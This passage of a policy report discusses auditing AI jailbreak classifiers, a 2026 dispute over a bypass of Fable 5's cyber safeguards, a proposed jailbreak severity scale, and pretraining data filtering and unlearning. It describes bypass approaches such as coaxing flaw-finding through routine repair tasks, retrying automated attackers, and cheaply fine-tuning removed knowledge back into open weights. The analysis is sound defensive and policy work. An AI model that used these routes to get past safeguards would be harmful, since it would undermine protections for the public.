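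A catch-rate test should use new types of attack from people whose attacks were not used to train the classifier. Sharma and colleagues used 5,681 attempts built with techniques that were absent from the training data. Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work had never been used in training. The auditor should run the test at the threshold the developer uses in practice and report the false-positive rate at the same threshold. The developer should not adjust the classifier using the test attacks. When Cunningham and colleagues compared combinations of classifiers, they chose the weighting that scored best on the same attacks they were reporting. This choice probably made little difference, because equal weights did almost as well.

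To measure false positives, the auditor can have the developer run the classifier on live requests without letting it block any. Anthropic did this for a month with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the January 2026 system would have refused 0.05% of traffic. That figure includes any harmful requests, so someone has to read a sample of the flagged requests to estimate how many were false positives. The auditor should also break the rate down by field, because a low average can hide a high rate in a small field. If biology made up 1% of traffic and received all the flags, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of biology requests were refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more for chemistry questions than for ordinary traffic.

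The number of hours experts take to find a jailbreak means little unless the auditor also records their skill, their tools and the feedback they received, and decides in advance how many questions a jailbreak must answer to count as "universal". Each type of harm needs its own figure. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for some other harmful content. The auditor should also record computing time, since automated attacks replace human time. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

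Repair time should run from when the developer receives a report until an outsider confirms that the live system resists the attack and close variants of it. The Institute could not confirm this for GPT-5.5, so by this definition the repair period had not ended at launch. In June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within 18 days of the government's order restricting the model. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often, so the auditor should measure false positives again after every repair.

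### Once the weights are out

None of these measurements applies to a copy of the model that someone else runs, because a text classifier runs on the developer's servers, separately from the model. A probe works on the model's internal activity, but it is still an extra calculation that whoever runs the weights can leave out. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a classifier alongside it, and a careful business may use it, but an attacker has no reason to. Davies reports that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and that comparison doesn't include the simpler option of removing the refusals by fine-tuning. A claim about a classifier's strength therefore depends on the weights being secure.

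## The Fable 5 suspension: a dispute over whether a safeguard was strong enough

In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks after the US government restricted access to it. Officials believed people could get past the model's safeguards. Nobody had agreed beforehand how strong those safeguards needed to be, so the two sides argued about the facts and the standard at the same time.

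The dispute concerned guardrails alone. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models have the same weights. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend critical software. If Fable 5's classifiers failed completely, any customer with a risky cyber request would get Mythos 5's abilities instead of those of the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests, with safeguards off, show how much that would matter:

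| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a full working exploit from known Firefox crashes | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Steps completed towards exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 40% |
| Reproducing a known flaw from a short description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

The gap is very large for writing exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system, but small for reproducing known flaws. The bypass that started the dispute mostly involved finding flaws.

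### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. At least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions ran without falling back to Opus, according to Fortune (2026). Within days, Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, to review the finding, according to another Fortune article (2026). Writing for Luta Security, Moussouris says the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused when asked outright for a security review, but it identified flaws while doing ordinary repair work. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic.

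It is unclear what else officials had seen. CNAS refers to researchers at Amazon and several other companies, while CyberScoop refers to Amazon and one other researcher. Anthropic understood that the government had received a single potential jailbreak.

The Commerce Department's export control directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS says the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

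Nationality is a poor proxy for the risk. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a German hospital's security team could not.

### What each side argued

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had jailbroken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and CEO Dario Amodei refused. Officials then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. They also reportedly reasoned that foreign adversaries could bypass the guardrails if American researchers could.

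Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws. It later tested other models on the same work. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws described in the Amazon report. All eight models it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

These tests are good evidence that the results in the Amazon report were unremarkable, but they don't show what else the same technique could have achieved. Known and planted flaws are fairly easy to find, so finding them is weak evidence of whether a user could have reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. A better test would have applied the technique to tasks like the Firefox one, where Mythos 5 usually succeeds and Opus 4.8 usually fails. Neither side is known to have published such a test.

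Anthropic also argued that recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. That is right if any bypass is grounds for a recall, since testers have found some way past the safeguards of every leading model. But an official could answer that the standard should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards. GPT-5.5 stayed on sale after the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for it in April. The Institute also rated GPT-5.5 below Mythos 5 on expert-level cyber tasks, so a breach of Fable 5's safeguards could expose more dangerous capabilities.

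Most of the outside experts who commented seem to have sided with Anthropic. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security specialists asked the government to rescind the order, and that Moussouris denied there had been a jailbreak. Moussouris considered fixing code ordinary defensive work and said any attempt to block it "would only weaken the model for defense".

### Was there a universal jailbreak?

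The UK AI Security Institute was able to jailbreak Fable 5 within hours, but Anthropic said on 12 June and again on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The system card, which quotes the Institute's findings, largely explains this apparent conflict.

In agent tasks, the Institute's jailbreak only sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row and could not reliably get it to complete a long task. The tests were still under way at launch, and the Institute was working on changes to the jailbreak that might succeed.

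In the system card, Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks "most or all cyber tasks simultaneously". Its test tasks include writing ransomware and compromising a target system. The Institute had not found a jailbreak that met this definition by launch. But Anthropic's 12 June statement describes a universal jailbreak more loosely, as a method that unblocks "a wide range of cyber capabilities". A jailbreak that gets answers to many separate questions might meet that description. So Anthropic's claim holds if the test is whether the model carries out attacks, but is doubtful if answering questions about them is enough.

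The system card also contains the closest thing to an advance claim about the safeguards' strength. Anthropic expected its classifiers "to hold up for several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". The Institute's results fit that expectation for complete attacks, but not for single answers. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards like Fable 5's, then needed five days to adapt the approach to the launch version.

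Other evidence suggests the safeguards were much stronger than those of earlier models. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could go back and try again after a block. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. A public bounty drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. But participants couldn't automate their attacks or retry from an earlier point, and the model they attacked was Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5.

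Anthropic published the Institute's findings on launch day, three days before the directive. The findings look more worrying than the Amazon report because they involved openly malicious tasks. Yet as far as Anthropic could tell, the government acted on the Amazon report.

### The repair and the end of the controls

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the answers that the classifier doesn't block may contain some information, but not enough to help an attacker.

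The change also caused more false alarms in routine coding and debugging, much as Moussouris had predicted. Anthropic did not say how many more. It could at least have shown the scale of the increase by updating the launch statistic on sessions that never fell back to Opus.

The repair may not have made anyone safer. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which, in Anthropic's comparison, had found the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block them too, a user can still get the same work done. The repair makes it harder to use the technique on problems that only Fable 5 could solve, but nobody had shown publicly that the technique worked on those.

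Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the directive. If Anthropic describes CAISI's view correctly, the department's specialists thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. CAISI is not known to have published its results, and "extraordinarily strong" is no easier to check than "robust". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this in its post.

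Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

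None of these specifies how strong a safeguard must be. Anthropic says it worked with the government to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute.

The second commitment includes taking part in a software-vulnerability clearinghouse that several agencies will share. Section 2(d) of the 2 June executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" set up the clearinghouse. Anthropic had worked with the White House and several departments while they developed the order's approach. Four weeks after the order, Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies government action, so the order does not seem to have settled that question.

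### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's answer to the missing standard is a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores four things, in the version that Anthropic published after restoring access:

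1. **Capability gain**: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
2. **Breadth**: how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one flaw scores zero.
3. **Ease of weaponisation**: how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into an attack.
4. **Discoverability**: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. One that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero.

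The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which they may raise but not lower. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous in itself, a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another. If capability gain is zero, however, the rating is CJS-0 regardless of the other scores.

The discretion to raise a level is necessary because adding the scores can rank a less serious jailbreak above a more serious one. Capability gain is scored from 0 to 4; suppose the other three scores are too. A jailbreak that barely helps an attacker (1) but is broad, effortless and public (4 each) would total 13. One that produces a single expert-level attack (4), but only through long and secret work (0 for the rest), would total 4. If that attack targeted software that most banks use, the second jailbreak would clearly be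 more serious.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been severe. A jailbreak that does the same today rates zero, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

On the published evidence, the Amazon finding would probably rate CJS-0 as well, because weaker models could match every result. But the assessor has to decide whether to compare only the reported outputs or everything the technique could produce. Matching the reported outputs justifies a zero only if the technique cannot produce anything better, and the officials feared that it could. The rule against lowering a score doesn't help, because a developer that wants a low rating can argue for zero capability gain at the start.

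### Another set of axes, and the critics

Four days before the government lifted the controls, CNAS proposed its own four axes in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents*. They overlap with Anthropic's, but not completely:

| Question about the jailbreak | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result, given what is already available? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
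| Does it work only for single answers, or also in long agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponisation | Partly under diffusion |
| How many people could get or reproduce it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

A depth score would be a useful addition because it would have shown that the Institute's jailbreak worked well for single answers, partly for agent tasks and not reliably for complete attacks. Anthropic's scale addresses depth only indirectly, through its note that a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack.

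CNAS also differs on who should do the scoring. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. Depending on the severity, the government would require a patch, limit access to verified users or cut off public access. CNAS doesn't say which scores would justify which response, so officials would still have to decide that during a crisis.

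Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, thinks a common scale is worthwhile but raises two objections. The first draws on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and inspired Anthropic's proposal. CVSS rates a flaw in isolation, without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores. The severity of a jailbreak also depends on the affected system, since a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot is much less serious than a jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers.

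That objection matters a lot to a business deciding what to repair first. It matters less in a case like Fable 5, where the fear was that attackers would use the model with tools and targets they chose, so the developer has to assume a dangerous setting.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that companies whose models the scale would rate are writing it. The newsletter Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors scoring their own flaws. Its author would prefer a body such as OWASP, a security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, and discloses being a founding member of that project. Anthropic still has a conflict of interest, because a high score in June would have supported the government's case for keeping Fable 5 off the market.

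### What has happened since July

In late November, Anthropic still called the scale an early draft on its page. No revised version has appeared, and no other company or government agency is known to have adopted the scale. Anthropic uses its terms in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, which lists the four axes and reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Fable 5. This assurance is weaker than the one from June, because Anthropic describes a critical jailbreak as universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that gives attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took experts a month to find might not qualify. The system card doesn't give CJS levels for the bypasses testers reported, so readers can't see how the scale works in practice.

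Anthropic has also changed what its safeguards are supposed to stop. Fable 5.1 lets all users search for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks such searches only in compiled programs, where the person searching is more likely to be an attacker. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrate them, but never to write a working exploit. Anthropic says its policy permits identifying flaws and writing such inputs. Much of what the Amazon researchers reported as a bypass in June would therefore have been permitted by September.

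The line between a failure and a permitted use also affects how to read test results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that all of them consisted of requests its policy allows. In four sessions the testers did get a working exploit, but a weaker model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's reading is plausible, but an outsider who disagreed about what the policy should allow would count the same sessions differently.

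### What a rule written in advance would have needed

A rule against all jailbreaks would be impossible to meet. Resilient Cyber describes a proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't cover how hard a bypass is to find or how much damage it allows, and a rule can set limits on both. Such a rule for a model like Fable 5 might have read as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

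- **What counts as a failure.** Before release, the developer and CAISI agree on 20 secret attack tasks that the model can complete with its safeguards off and that none of five named public models can complete. The safeguards fail if one technique gets the protected model through three or more of them.
- **How hard the testers try.** Two specialists have five working days and the access of an ordinary customer.
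- **Who confirms it.** CAISI reproduces the bypass and gives the developer written evidence within two days.
- **What the repair must achieve.** The developer has a week to block the technique and its close variants, without blocking more than 1% of routine coding requests.
- **What happens otherwise.** The government first limits the model to verified users, and orders a full withdrawal only if that is not enough.

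On the public evidence, the Amazon finding would not have triggered this rule, because other models could do everything the report described. The Institute's jailbreak came closer but would not have triggered it at launch either. It would have been the obvious one to keep testing.

Officials could fairly object that the rule is slow, since a foreign intelligence service could exploit a bypass while CAISI was still trying to reproduce it. An emergency power would address this by letting the government suspend access immediately on evidence of a serious threat. The suspension would lapse after ten days unless CAISI confirmed the failure. Under that power, Fable 5 would have been back by 22 June at the latest unless CAISI had confirmed a failure.

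The comparison with other models is more troublesome. It stops the government from recalling a model over work that anyone can do with other models, but, like the competitor clauses in developers' safety frameworks, it lets one careless company lower the standard for everyone. Fixing the list of comparison models at release would prevent this, but it would hold the developer to a baseline that might be out of date within months. The rule would also have to specify who may redefine the protected behaviour and how much notice they must give. Otherwise, Anthropic could turn a failure into a permitted use by changing its own policy.

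## Removing dangerous knowledge by data filtering and unlearning

Data filtering and unlearning aim to leave a model without dangerous knowledge, so that someone who gets past safeguards like Fable 5's classifiers finds little to misuse. Filtering removes hazardous documents from the training data before pretraining, while unlearning changes a trained model to remove dangerous knowledge it has already learned. Filtering has done better in published tests. But in the cases where researchers have worked out the cost, someone with the model's weights and suitable text could teach a filtered model the missing knowledge for under $100.

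### How a filter works

A pretraining dataset contains hundreds of millions of documents or more, so a program has to sort them. The program scores each document by how likely it is to contain hazardous material and drops those that score above a threshold. The developer then trains the model from scratch on what is left. A stricter threshold removes more hazardous text but also more ordinary science.

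O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe the best-documented filter of this kind. They worked mainly at EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute. Their filter has two stages, which keeps it cheap:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. The program searches every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained too few of them to need another check.
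2. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, scores the remaining documents, and the program drops those above the threshold.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their "strong" filter removed every document that the word list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a final phase that used more specialised text. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase.

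O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons. A model can score above chance on this test without that knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and their scores on subjects outside biology did not fall.

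They then tried to teach the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, while earlier safeguards added after pretraining had generally failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not help the filtered models answer the biology questions, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity when it processes harmful material.

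### Anthropic's experiments and token filtering

Anthropic's results are more modest. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of scoring documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, was the most accurate on a set of test documents but cost too much to run on the whole dataset, so the researchers used a much smaller classifier that was almost as accurate.

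Chen and colleagues also tried the small classifier with Sonnet as a second check. A model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly *better* on weapons questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect this is because real documents differ from the test documents, which a language model had written. An auditor therefore can't judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy and has to test the model trained on the filtered data.

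With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction, because it counts only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

The calculation is fair, but the unfiltered model knew little, so the experiment is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a capable model. Chen and colleagues also left the effect of later fine-tuning for future work.

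Dropping whole documents loses useful text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that look harmless. Models can learn from such short passages, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from short French phrases in English documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead. The training program either lets the model read a flagged token without learning to predict it, or replaces the token with a placeholder. The models were too small to have dangerous skills, so Rathi and Radford filtered out medical content as a stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

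They measured the effect as a slowdown:

slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

In the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, dropping documents produced about a 30-fold slowdown, and replacing tokens produced a slowdown of over 7,000-fold. The models with token filtering scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging, though 1.8 billion parameters is very small.

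A developer could also choose which training data to remove based on its influence on the model instead of its topic. *Bergson* (2026) estimates how much each token contributes to a model's score on biosecurity questions. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens raised the model's error on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

### Filtering in released models

Developers filter the training data of models they release, but they publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content in 2025, but none said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is somewhat more specific. The developer removed personal data and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content from Beam's pretraining data, and says it will add detection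 tailored to individual harms in future. A developer that says it "filters its training data for safety" may therefore not be filtering out information about weapons.

The clearest examples of filtering against biological misuse come from specialised models. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The training data for ESM3-open, a protein model, similarly excludes viral proteins.

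### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning use 305 million tokens, less than 0.06% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50. They treat it as roughly enough to restore the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how long the models resisted fine-tuning. Computing power is no obstacle on either reading, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run a few thousand.

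They expect the attacker's main problem to be finding good training text. WMDP and its accompanying data cost over $200,000 to make, and text about actual weapons would be harder to assemble than the fairly harmless substitutes researchers use. Their expectation is plausible, but nobody has measured how good the text needs to be.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on viral protein sequences, most of which are public and therefore easy to get. They left these sequences out of the training data for protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences much as language models learn from text. The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made them worse at predicting viral proteins and barely affected their other predictions. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost $47 to $79 for the largest model.

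Restoring the 650-million-parameter model's performance on pathogens of concern took about a third as much computation as restoring its performance on unclassified viruses and viruses that infect bacteria. Its performance on influenza A had already recovered by the first check.

Maiwald and colleagues found that the amount of retraining needed rose with model size, so it could become a real obstacle for much larger models. Rathi and Radford, by contrast, found that larger models needed less retraining as a share of their original training. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

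A model can lack some knowledge and still be easy to teach, so how long a filter protects an open-weight model depends mostly on how hard the missing material is to collect. Filtering therefore makes more sense for unpublished or scattered laboratory know-how than for gene sequences that anyone can download.

### What filtering cannot stop

A filtered model can still use hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no tested combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and access to the abstract.

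A search tool creates the same problem because it gives the model the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues reply that users could have run the search themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but less so when an agent reads hundreds of papers and explains to a novice how they fit together.

For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful. The developer can keep dangerous material out of the weights, store it in a separate database, and let only vetted researchers use the model with that database.

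Filtering also leaves general science in the training data, and a capable model might work out the missing facts from it. The experiments hardly test this, because the models were small and O'Brien and colleagues had not trained theirs to follow instructions. Maiwald and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from proteins. They fine-tuned a filtered model on laboratory measurements of *non-viral* proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap with the unfiltered model, which had no such fine-tuning, in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33% on a separate set of viral tests. The result shows that permitted data can make up for part of what a filter removed, although the model was not reasoning through a problem as a chatbot would. Leading models reason far better than any model in these studies, so a developer should not assume that they will be unable to work out what was removed.

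Finally, filtering works badly against general tendencies, such as abusive language or compliance with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise technical knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a model can become rude or compliant without seeing any particular document. Filtering is therefore a reasonable response to a demand about biological weapons, but not to a demand that a model "behave safely".

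### Unlearning, and the example of RMU

Unlearning spares the developer from repeating pretraining, which is by far its main attraction. The developer collects a "forget set" of text about the unwanted subject and a "retain set" of text about everything else. In the simplest method, training then tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain).

Each loss on the right measures how badly the model predicts that set of text. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, while the second term keeps it good at predicting the retain set. The number *α* sets how much the retain loss counts. Suppose a change to the weights would raise the forget loss by 1 and the retain loss by 0.3. With *α* = 1, the total falls by 0.7, so training pushes the weights towards that change. If *α* is 5, the same change raises the total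 by 0.5, and training pushes the weights away from it.

*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods for AI agents, distinguishes methods that change the weights from methods that intervene only while the model runs, for instance by filtering its reasoning. Methods that leave the weights unchanged preserve general ability but, like classifiers, do not protect an open-weight model.

Later work most often uses Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as the comparison method. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with the WMDP test, whose published version has 3,668 questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, so that the researchers could publish the test without helping an attacker. As a check, Li and colleagues kept private 122 biology questions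 that were more sensitive. Models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

RMU works on the model's internal activity rather than its answers. Let *h*(*t*) be the activity in one chosen layer when the original model reads token *t*, and *h*′(*t*) the activity in the model undergoing unlearning. The two terms are

*L*(forget) = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *c* × *u*‖² over hazardous text,

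*L*(retain) = average of ‖*h*′(*t*) − *h*(*t*)‖² over harmless text.

Here *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and *c* sets how strong the activity should be. Training minimises *L*(forget) + *α* × *L*(retain). The forget term has a plus sign this time because it measures the distance to a meaningless target. When the model processes text about a hazardous subject, its later layers receive something close to noise and can't produce a sensible answer. Its activity on harmless text, here taken from Wikipedia, should stay the same. Li and colleagues needed to change only three layers.

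| Model | Biology questions, before and after | Cybersecurity questions, before and after | General knowledge (MMLU), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

These scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the removal looks nearly complete. Li and colleagues also trained simple probes to find the right answers in the models' internal activity, and the probes did only slightly better than chance. But they suspected that RMU might obscure knowledge more than remove it. They left later fine-tuning out of their threat model because the developer of a hosted model can apply unlearning right before users get access. That is reasonable for a hosted model, but fine-tuning is the most obvious attack on an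 open-weight one.

### Removed or only hidden?

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should give no clue to which year is correct. In symbols, with *θ* for the original weights, *U* for the unlearning process and *Y* for the correct answer,

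*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned knowledge remains in a large model's weights, so researchers designed a test that approximates it. They applied unlearning to facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and asked it about the remaining fifth. The retraining could not have taught the model those answers, so if it scored better than chance, some of the knowledge must have survived in the weights.

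Every method, including RMU, failed on the versions of Llama 3 8B that kept at least 95% of their accuracy elsewhere. After retraining, these versions reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. This recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 70% on questions with four options, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of its accuracy above chance had come back.

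Later work mostly agrees that unlearning is easy to undo. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that fine-tuning a model treated with the unlearning method RMU on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of its hazardous capabilities. It also cites a finding that unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than ordinary safety training. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can accidentally undo unlearning, and researchers still don't understand well why the knowledge returns so easily.

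*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an online analysis, reports that removing the noise from an RMU model's internal activity recovered much of the hazardous knowledge, but not all of it. RMU may therefore partly damage the knowledge as well as hide it.

A model can behave perfectly in a test of unlearning while the knowledge remains in its weights, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. Yet when they retrained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster than the one that had never trained on Korean. The same happened with multiplication and division.

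When a method adjusts a finished model, it is usually more accurate to say that a capability has been hidden than removed. A developer that claims to have removed a capability this way should have to show how the model responds to retraining, because test scores can't distinguish a removed capability from a hidden one.

Filtering does better than unlearning, but how much better depends on the filter. Among Rathi and Radford's largest models, one trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text to regain its medical skill as one unlearned with RMU, while one trained with ordinary document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found that document filtering beat other safeguards by more than a factor of ten. The results may differ because Rathi and Radford measured how well the models predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured how well they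 answered questions.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues also found that distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate the outputs of an existing one, makes unlearning more robust. If the existing model has undergone unlearning, its outputs don't show the unwanted skill, so the new model can't learn it from them. In their language and arithmetic tests, the new models were much harder to retrain in the unwanted skill than the models they imitated, and in some cases nearly as hard as models trained only on filtered data.

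Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

new starting weights = (1 − *α*) × old weights + *α* × *β* × random noise.

With *α* = 0 the model keeps its old weights, and as *α* approaches 1 it loses them entirely. (This *α* is unrelated to the one in the unlearning formula.) More damage made the unlearning more robust, but the repair then took more computation. At its strongest setting, the method matched perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation, and the developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

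The results on WMDP were less impressive. The method made Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, more resistant to relearning, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they used too little data to repair the model, only 0.015% of the amount Google used to train it. A large developer could afford far more data, and many already distil big models into cheaper ones, so unlearning before that step would add little cost. Still, at best, they hope for a model that relearns as slowly as one trained on filtered data.

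A forget set can never list everything harmful. In *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026), the developer instead specifies only what the model should keep, and training makes it forget the rest. This could suit a narrow customer service or medical product, but not a general assistant, which needs broad knowledge.

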